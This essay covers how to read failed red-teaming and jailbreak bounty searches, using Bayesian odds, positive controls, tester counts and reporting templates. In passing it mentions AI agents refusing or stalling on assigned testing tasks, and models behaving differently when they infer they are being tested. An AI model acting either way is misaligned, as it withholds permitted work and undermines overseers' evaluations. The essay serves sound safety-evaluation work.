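| Testers | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339, perhaps only those who passed the first question | Some organisations named, no number of people |
| Hours | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 | "Thousands" |
| Skill | Mostly people with jailbreaking experience, by their own account | Not given | Not given |
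| Access and feedback | Description of the defences, usually one retry | Automated grader | Not given |
| What counted as success | Ten answers with at least half the detail | Eight detailed answers with one jailbreak | A method that "very broadly" bypasses the safeguards |

The upper bound on the chance that another tester would succeed depends on how many people searched, not just on their total hours. Testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5's bounty. If they averaged 11 hours each, as in the demo, there were about 92 of them, and the bound is 3.2%. If they averaged 26 hours, as in the earlier bounty, there were about 39, and the bound is 7.4%. Ten people with 100 hours each would give a bound of 26%, though for a much more thorough search by each person.

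The system card for Fable 5 divides the testing into four parts: UK AISI, the bug bounty, Anthropic's own staff and other outside testers. This is more useful than one total, which would hide which kind of search failed, because an hour from a specialist who knows the defences in detail is not the same as an hour from a newcomer.

A list of organisations can also make testing look more varied over time than it was if the same ones test repeatedly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank UK AISI, CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for red teaming versions of Anthropic's later classifiers. UK AISI and the US government also tested Fable 5. Repeat testers know the defences better than newcomers, but they may keep missing the same weaknesses.

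Anthropic now invites security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. A lack of serious reports will be hard to interpret unless the company publishes how many people searched, for how long and against which version of the safeguards.

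## How many independent testers a null result needs

The rule of three uses the number of failed campaigns to put an upper bound on the next tester's chance of success. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know instead how much those failures should lower the probability that the system is unsafe. This is hardly more difficult to calculate, but it requires two success rates that developers rarely measure.

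### From failed campaigns to the odds that a system is unsafe

Let $q_1$ be the chance that one campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If $n$ independent campaigns fail, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds of unsafe after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

The odds are the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. Kaur applies this formula to red teaming in her July 2026 preprint, which she wrote alone at the research arm of the security firm APIsec. She measures the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. She claims no mathematical novelty, and the rates in her examples are illustrative:

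| $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Failed campaigns | Bits of evidence | Probability of unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 5 | 15.85 | 0.002% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 | 12% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | any number | 0 | 50% |

One failure by testers who break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones is stronger evidence that a system is acceptable than five failures by testers who break nearly everything. The second group's failures are due to bad luck, whichever kind of system they test. Kaur concludes that a red team's success rate against weak systems is a poor measure of how informative its failures are.

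A campaign can succeed against an acceptable system if the judge counts harmless outputs as successes, or if the organiser counts very minor failures. Amazon's researchers succeeded against Claude Fable 5 under a rule that counted any bypass, although Anthropic still considered the system acceptable. A stricter rule lowers $q_0$, but it usually lowers $q_1$ too.

$q_0$ is hard to measure because no chatbot is known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for it, which gives a lower bound on the strength of the evidence. Setting $q_0$ to zero reduces the formula to $(1-q_1)^n$, the chance that every tester misses. This assumption is the most favourable to the developer, and the calculations below use it unless they give another value.

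Successes usually change the odds much more than failures. A success multiplies the odds by $q_1/q_0$. If $q_1$ is 33% and $q_0$ is 1%, one success multiplies them by 33, while one failure multiplies them by only 0.68. About nine failures would cancel out one success.

How far the odds must fall depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay an acceptable one. If it is 100 times as bad, the developer should release only when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, this takes three failed campaigns at Kaur's rates of 0.9 and 0.1, but 90 if $q_1$ is 0.05 and $q_0$ is zero. At those lower rates, 47 would be enough if the developer had good reason to start from a 10% probability that the system is unsafe.

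The usual target is a 5% chance that every tester misses a weakness that exists. If the odds that it exists start out even, a null result at that target lowers them to 1 to 20. By the same reasoning, that is low enough to justify release only if an unsafe release is no more than 20 times as bad as a needless delay. Few people would set the ratio that low for a weakness that could help someone make a biological weapon.

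### What counts as one trial

A tester who sends a hundred connected prompts has run one trial. Each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones, so if the tester starts with a mistaken idea of how the safeguard works, all hundred may fail for the same reason. The upper bound on the success rate would be 3% if the prompts were counted as 100 independent trials, but it is 95% if they are counted as one failed campaign. Kaur thinks counting connected prompts as independent trials is the most likely way for someone to misuse her formula in an evaluator's favour.

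Developers can also confuse units in automated tests. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were bad. Users receive individual responses, and the published figures are not enough to calculate what share of responses were bad.

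For Kaur, an independent repetition starts from the beginning, with a different person (or a different random seed, if the attacker is a program) and nothing carried over from earlier attempts. Human testers therefore need new conversations and must not see each other's notes. They also need the same version of the system, because if the developer fixes something halfway through, the later testers are searching a different target.

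These conditions are necessary, but fifty people working separately through the same checklist would meet them and still all miss whatever it leaves out. Similarly, the ten security professionals who relied on a browser all missed the same weak password. An organiser who wants each failed search to add evidence should also vary the method.

A group of testers who share an employer or training counts as more than one independent trial but fewer than one per tester. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of testers by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within it. Kaur applies it to prompts built from the same templates, but it works for people too. Suppose 50 testers come from five firms, ten from each, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 50 count as about 26 independent testers.

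This correction is rough, and Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for a better estimate. If $q_1$ averages 5%, that model gives a 17% chance that all 50 testers miss the weakness, about the same as for 35 independent testers. With 50 independent testers, the chance would be 8%.

### Measuring $q_1$ with a positive control

The formula requires a value for $q_1$, which cannot be estimated from a search that found nothing. To estimate it, the organiser has to run a positive control, in which testers search a system with a known weakness of the relevant kind. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

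Suppose a developer has an older model that is vulnerable to a universal jailbreak. Twelve testers attack it, and four succeed. Twelve different testers from the same pool then attack the new model, and all fail. The estimate of $q_1$ is 4/12, or 33%. If the new model were as vulnerable as the old one, the chance of twelve failures would be $(2/3)^{12}$, or 0.8%.

That figure treats 33% as exact, but four successes in twelve give a 95% confidence interval of 9.9% to 65%. If the true rate were 9.9%, twelve testers would all fail 29% of the time, so this result could easily occur even if the new model were as weak as the old one. Reducing that chance below 5% would require 29 testers on the new model.

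The uncertainty comes from the control, so the developer can reduce it by having more people test the older model. If 36 people had tested that model and 12 had succeeded, the estimate would still be 33%, but the lower end of the interval would rise to 18.6%. At that success rate, the chance of twelve failures on the new model would be 9%. A few dozen campaigns on the older model can make every later null result easier to interpret, though developers may be reluctant to spend most of their testing budget on a model they already know is vulnerable.

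We can also compare the two groups without choosing a value for $q_1$. Four of the 24 testers succeeded, all against the older model. If the models were equally weak, any four of the 24 would be equally likely to be the ones who succeeded, and the chance that all four would be in the older model's group is 4.7%. This is reasonably good evidence that the new model is harder to break, though much weaker than a chance of 0.8% would be.

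The example covers only weaknesses as easy to find as the one in the older model. If the developer has fixed that jailbreak but left one that only one tester in a hundred would find, twelve testers will all miss it 89% of the time. A developer could use several controls of different difficulty, but even the hardest must be a weakness that somebody has already found.

A control can also make testers look better than they are:

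- Testers may search harder if they know which system is the control, so the organiser should not tell them.
- People may have published attacks on the older model, as happened with the first system in UK AISI's comparison of expert times.
- A model may behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. Kaur points out that $q_1$ would then be too high for the new model if the control does not do the same.

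A developer who offers failed attacks as evidence of safety is relying on some value of $q_1$, so the argument is quantitative even if the developer never states that value. Some people doubt that red teaming should produce such numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. They also cite Friedler and others, who drew partly on the 2023 DEF CON exercise to argue that red teaming cannot effectively assess the harms AI does in society. Both are good reasons not to claim too much.

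### How many testers to hire

The table gives the number of independent testers needed for the chance that all of them miss a weakness to fall below 5%. The middle column assumes $q_1$ is the same for every weakness. In the last column, $q_1$ is the average, and the values for individual weaknesses follow a Beta(1, $b$) distribution with that average.

| $q_1$ | Testers needed if every weakness is equally hard to find | Testers needed if difficulty varies |
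|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 77 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 172 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 362 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,882 |

In the last column, the average chance that all $n$ testers miss is $b/(b+n)$, where $b = (1-q_1)/q_1$. When the average detection probability is 0.50, all values between 0 and 1 are equally common. At lower averages, most weaknesses are harder to find than the average and a few are much easier. The more uneven distribution used earlier, Beta(0.5, 9.5), needed about 3,700 testers at an average of 0.05, so the column's figure of 362 is far from the worst case.

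Shared difficulty also makes extra testers less useful. If $q_1$ is a constant 0.10, the probability that all testers miss is 4.7% with 29 testers and 0.2% with 58. If difficulty varies as in the table, the same doubling lowers the probability only from 24% to 13%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, describes the same effect for repeated prompts. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many requests falls only as a power law because some requests almost never succeed.

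An organiser with 30 testers can rule out weaknesses that at least one tester in ten would find. For rarer weaknesses, hiring a few more testers does not help much. Kaur argues similarly that below a certain failure rate, no automated test of feasible size provides enough evidence, and that the developer should admit this and rely on something else. Raising $q_1$ is often a cheaper way to learn more than hiring more testers. If better access and more time raise it from 0.05 to 0.20, 14 testers provide as much evidence as 59 did before.

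### Many short searches or a few long ones

Stanford AIMS Lab compares two ways to use 50 hours of testing. An organiser could hire 50 people for an hour each to try many kinds of attack, or five experts for ten hours each, with each expert concentrating on one kind. The short searches cover more of what could go wrong, while the long ones produce attacks that can defeat a well-defended model, so neither plan is always better.

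Which one finds a particular weakness depends on how the chance of finding it grows with time. Here are three invented cases:

| The weakness | Chance that 50 testers miss it in one hour each | Chance that 5 testers miss it in ten hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Every tester has a 5% chance of finding it in any hour | 8% | 8% |
| Nobody can find it in the first five hours, and after that the chance is 10% an hour | 100% | 7% |
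| One tester in five has the right idea, and half of those find it within an hour and 90% within ten | 0.5% | 37% |

The total number of hours is enough to interpret a failure only in the first case. A long search is essential when testers must first learn how the defence works, while a large group is better when success depends mainly on an unusual idea. The organiser does not know which kind of weakness is present, so it makes sense to run some long searches and some with many testers, and to report the two separately.

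Tests of AI agents suggest that modest limits could hide substantial abilities. AISI and the firm Irregular gave recent models unusually large budgets for cyberattack tasks, with 50 million tokens in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's, and the newer models used the extra budget productively. People do not work like these agents, but a one-hour limit could similarly hide what human testers are able to find.

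Organisers can also record more than success or failure. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose drawing a curve for each tester that plots the number of harmful requests the model has fulfilled against the hours spent evading the safeguards. Suppose one tester gets answers to seven of ten requests in 26 hours, with the number still rising, and another gets none in the same time. Both have failed to find a universal jailbreak, but their curves show that the first might well have succeeded with another week.

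### Using minor findings to judge what testers missed

Testers who find no serious vulnerability often report many minor ones. It is risky to estimate the detection probability for serious vulnerabilities from the minor ones, as the following invented example shows.

Twelve testers search a system and find no critical weakness. On average, six of them found each low-severity weakness, three found each medium-severity one, and 1.5 found each high-severity one. If there are equally many weaknesses at each of these three levels, the average chance that a tester finds a given weakness is 29%. If that rate also applied to a critical weakness, the chance that all twelve would miss it is 1.6%. But the number of finders halves with each step up in severity. If that pattern continues, each tester would have about a 6% chance of finding a critical weakness, and the chance that all twelve would miss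 it is 46%.

Even 6% could be too high, because the average of 1.5 leaves out high-severity weaknesses that nobody found. The trend also might not continue, since the Bugcrowd and Chromium figures conflict on whether the most severe vulnerabilities have fewer finders. An organiser should therefore calculate the result with and without the trend, and treat a large difference as a reason to run a proper control.

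Minor findings are a more dependable sign that a search took place. If a tester reports several small weaknesses but no serious one, the organiser at least knows that the tester was working, had access, and could recognise some failures. Some AI agents, by contrast, returned empty reports because they had refused the task or stalled.

### When to stop

Many red-teaming exercises stop when the money or time runs out. Organisers would do better to set a target before the search begins, such as how far the odds of a vulnerability must fall to justify release, and continue until enough testers have failed that the target is reached, or until one succeeds. Stopping this way does not distort the calculation as long as the organiser reports every campaign, because the chance of $n$ failures is the same whether or not the organiser had planned to hire more people.

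Restarting the count after each fix distorts the result. Suppose ten testers attack a system, and each has an independent 10% chance of finding a serious weakness. The developer fixes whatever they find and hires ten new testers, repeating this until a round finds nothing. Even if every fix were useless, each round would have a $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, chance of finding nothing. The developer would get a clean round in about three rounds on average, and almost certainly within ten rounds. Reporting only the last round would then present a chance result as an improvement. Fixes usually help, but readers need the results of the earlier rounds to judge how much.

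The value of another campaign also falls as failures accumulate. Take the row of the table with an average $q_1$ of 0.10 and varying difficulty, and start from even odds that there is a weakness. After $n$ failures, the probability that the weakness exists is $9/(18+n)$, and if it does, the next tester's chance of finding it is $1/(10+n)$. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the next campaign succeeds:

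$$\frac{9}{(18+n)(10+n)}$$

The chance of finding the weakness is 5% for the first tester and, if all earlier testers fail, 0.5% for the thirtieth. If a campaign costs \$20,000 and finding the weakness in time would save \$10 million, another campaign is worth its price as long as its chance of success is above 0.2%. The developer should therefore stop after 54 failures. The probability that a weakness exists is then still 12.5%, so further testing can stop being worth the money before it has shown that the system is safe enough to release.

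Automated tests have more refined stopping rules. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that keeps sampling a model's answers where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable. In a test with 200 items and ten planned runs per item, the method removed between 57% and 97% of the trials. It is slower to stop for weak models, where rare successes matter most. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool for applying the method.

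The same principle could apply to human testing. Once several testers have quickly got a chatbot to break its rules on medical advice, the organiser would learn little from further attempts and can move other testers to subjects where everyone has failed so far. But a long run of failures can make an estimate look stable, so the organiser should check its upper bound before deciding that a subject needs no more work.

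### Attackers who adapt and outnumber the testers

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic but object that it describes hired testers rather than real attackers. A developer hires a few dozen testers, while anyone can attack a released system, learn from its replies and share what works.

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* makes a similar argument about ordinary software. In his example, a defender called Brian gets 10 million hours of testing a year, and an attacker called Paddy gets far less. After a year, Brian has found 100,000 bugs and Paddy has found one. The chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 10%, which implies that the software has about a million bugs. Brian would find it within ten years, but by then Paddy would have nine more. The argument depends on there being so many vulnerabilities that, in Anderson's words, "different testers find different bugs".

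An AI model may have fewer universal jailbreaks than a large operating system has bugs, but attackers can still have an advantage simply because there are more of them. Suppose exactly one person among 50 testers and 4,950 attackers would find a certain jailbreak. If each is equally likely to be that person, there is a 99% chance that an attacker will find it and all 50 testers will miss it.

The objection is therefore right that a null result from a small group cannot show that nobody will ever break a system. But such a result can still support a claim about how much effort an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues build their safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low, on this narrower claim. They estimate how long attackers would need to get past the safeguards and compare that with how long attackers would be willing to keep trying.

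For this to work, the testers must be at least as capable as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with little relevant experience and less than \$30,000. Their testers are skilled contractors and bounty hunters, who can use anything such a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets. The contractors receive a bonus for getting past the safeguards and hold no shares in the developer, so they have no reason to want the search to fail.

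Clymer and colleagues deal with adaptation by continuing to test after release. Testers may spend months on a search and can try any attacks that have appeared online. The developer has to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, which left time to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

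The three-month estimate depends on example parameters, and Clymer and colleagues accept that such figures will be highly uncertain in practice. The approach also assumes that a serious attack takes weeks and many requests. It would not help if an attacker could do great damage with a single answer, or if a chatbot leaked confidential records the first time someone tricked it. For harms like these the number of attackers does matter, and the developer needs evidence other than failed searches, or a defence that limits the damage when a safeguard fails.

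Any null result also goes out of date, because attackers keep learning after testing ends. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly for this reason, and that they have third parties gather or review the evidence.

### What a report of a null result should state

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a failure to identify risks does not mean the risks are low. It adds that the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can change the outcome. Readers therefore need these details to interpret a failed search.

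Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, she found only one rate of harmful outputs reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to judge whether the trials were independent.

Her template covers automated tests as well as people. For a human search, most of what a reader needs fits in a short table, filled in here for the invented example with twelve testers:

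| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, safeguards and settings, unchanged throughout, with the share of ordinary requests refused |
| Success | One jailbreak that gets usable answers to at least nine of ten forbidden questions, a rule set before testing began |
| Judges | Two specialists working separately, with their agreement and their error rates on known cases |
| Campaigns | 12 started, 12 completed, 0 successful |
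| Effort | 30 to 45 hours per tester, listed individually |
| Testers | Three from each of four firms, with their experience, pay and any financial ties to the developer |
| Independence | No shared notes, with each tester's methods and sources of ideas listed |
| Access | Ordinary chat window, description of the safeguards, unlimited retries, no automated grader |
| Positive control | 4 of 12 other testers from the same pool broke an older model under the same conditions |
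| Success against acceptable systems | Not measured, assumed to be zero |
| Other findings | Every minor finding, with its severity and the number of testers who made it |
| Earlier rounds | One, with 2 successes among 10 testers, followed by a fix |
| Strength of the result | If the new model were as weak as the control, 12 failures would have a probability of 0.8% at the estimated $q_1$ of 33%, and 29% at the lower limit of 9.9% |
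| Limits of the claim | Covers only weaknesses at least as easy to find as the control's, on this version of the system |
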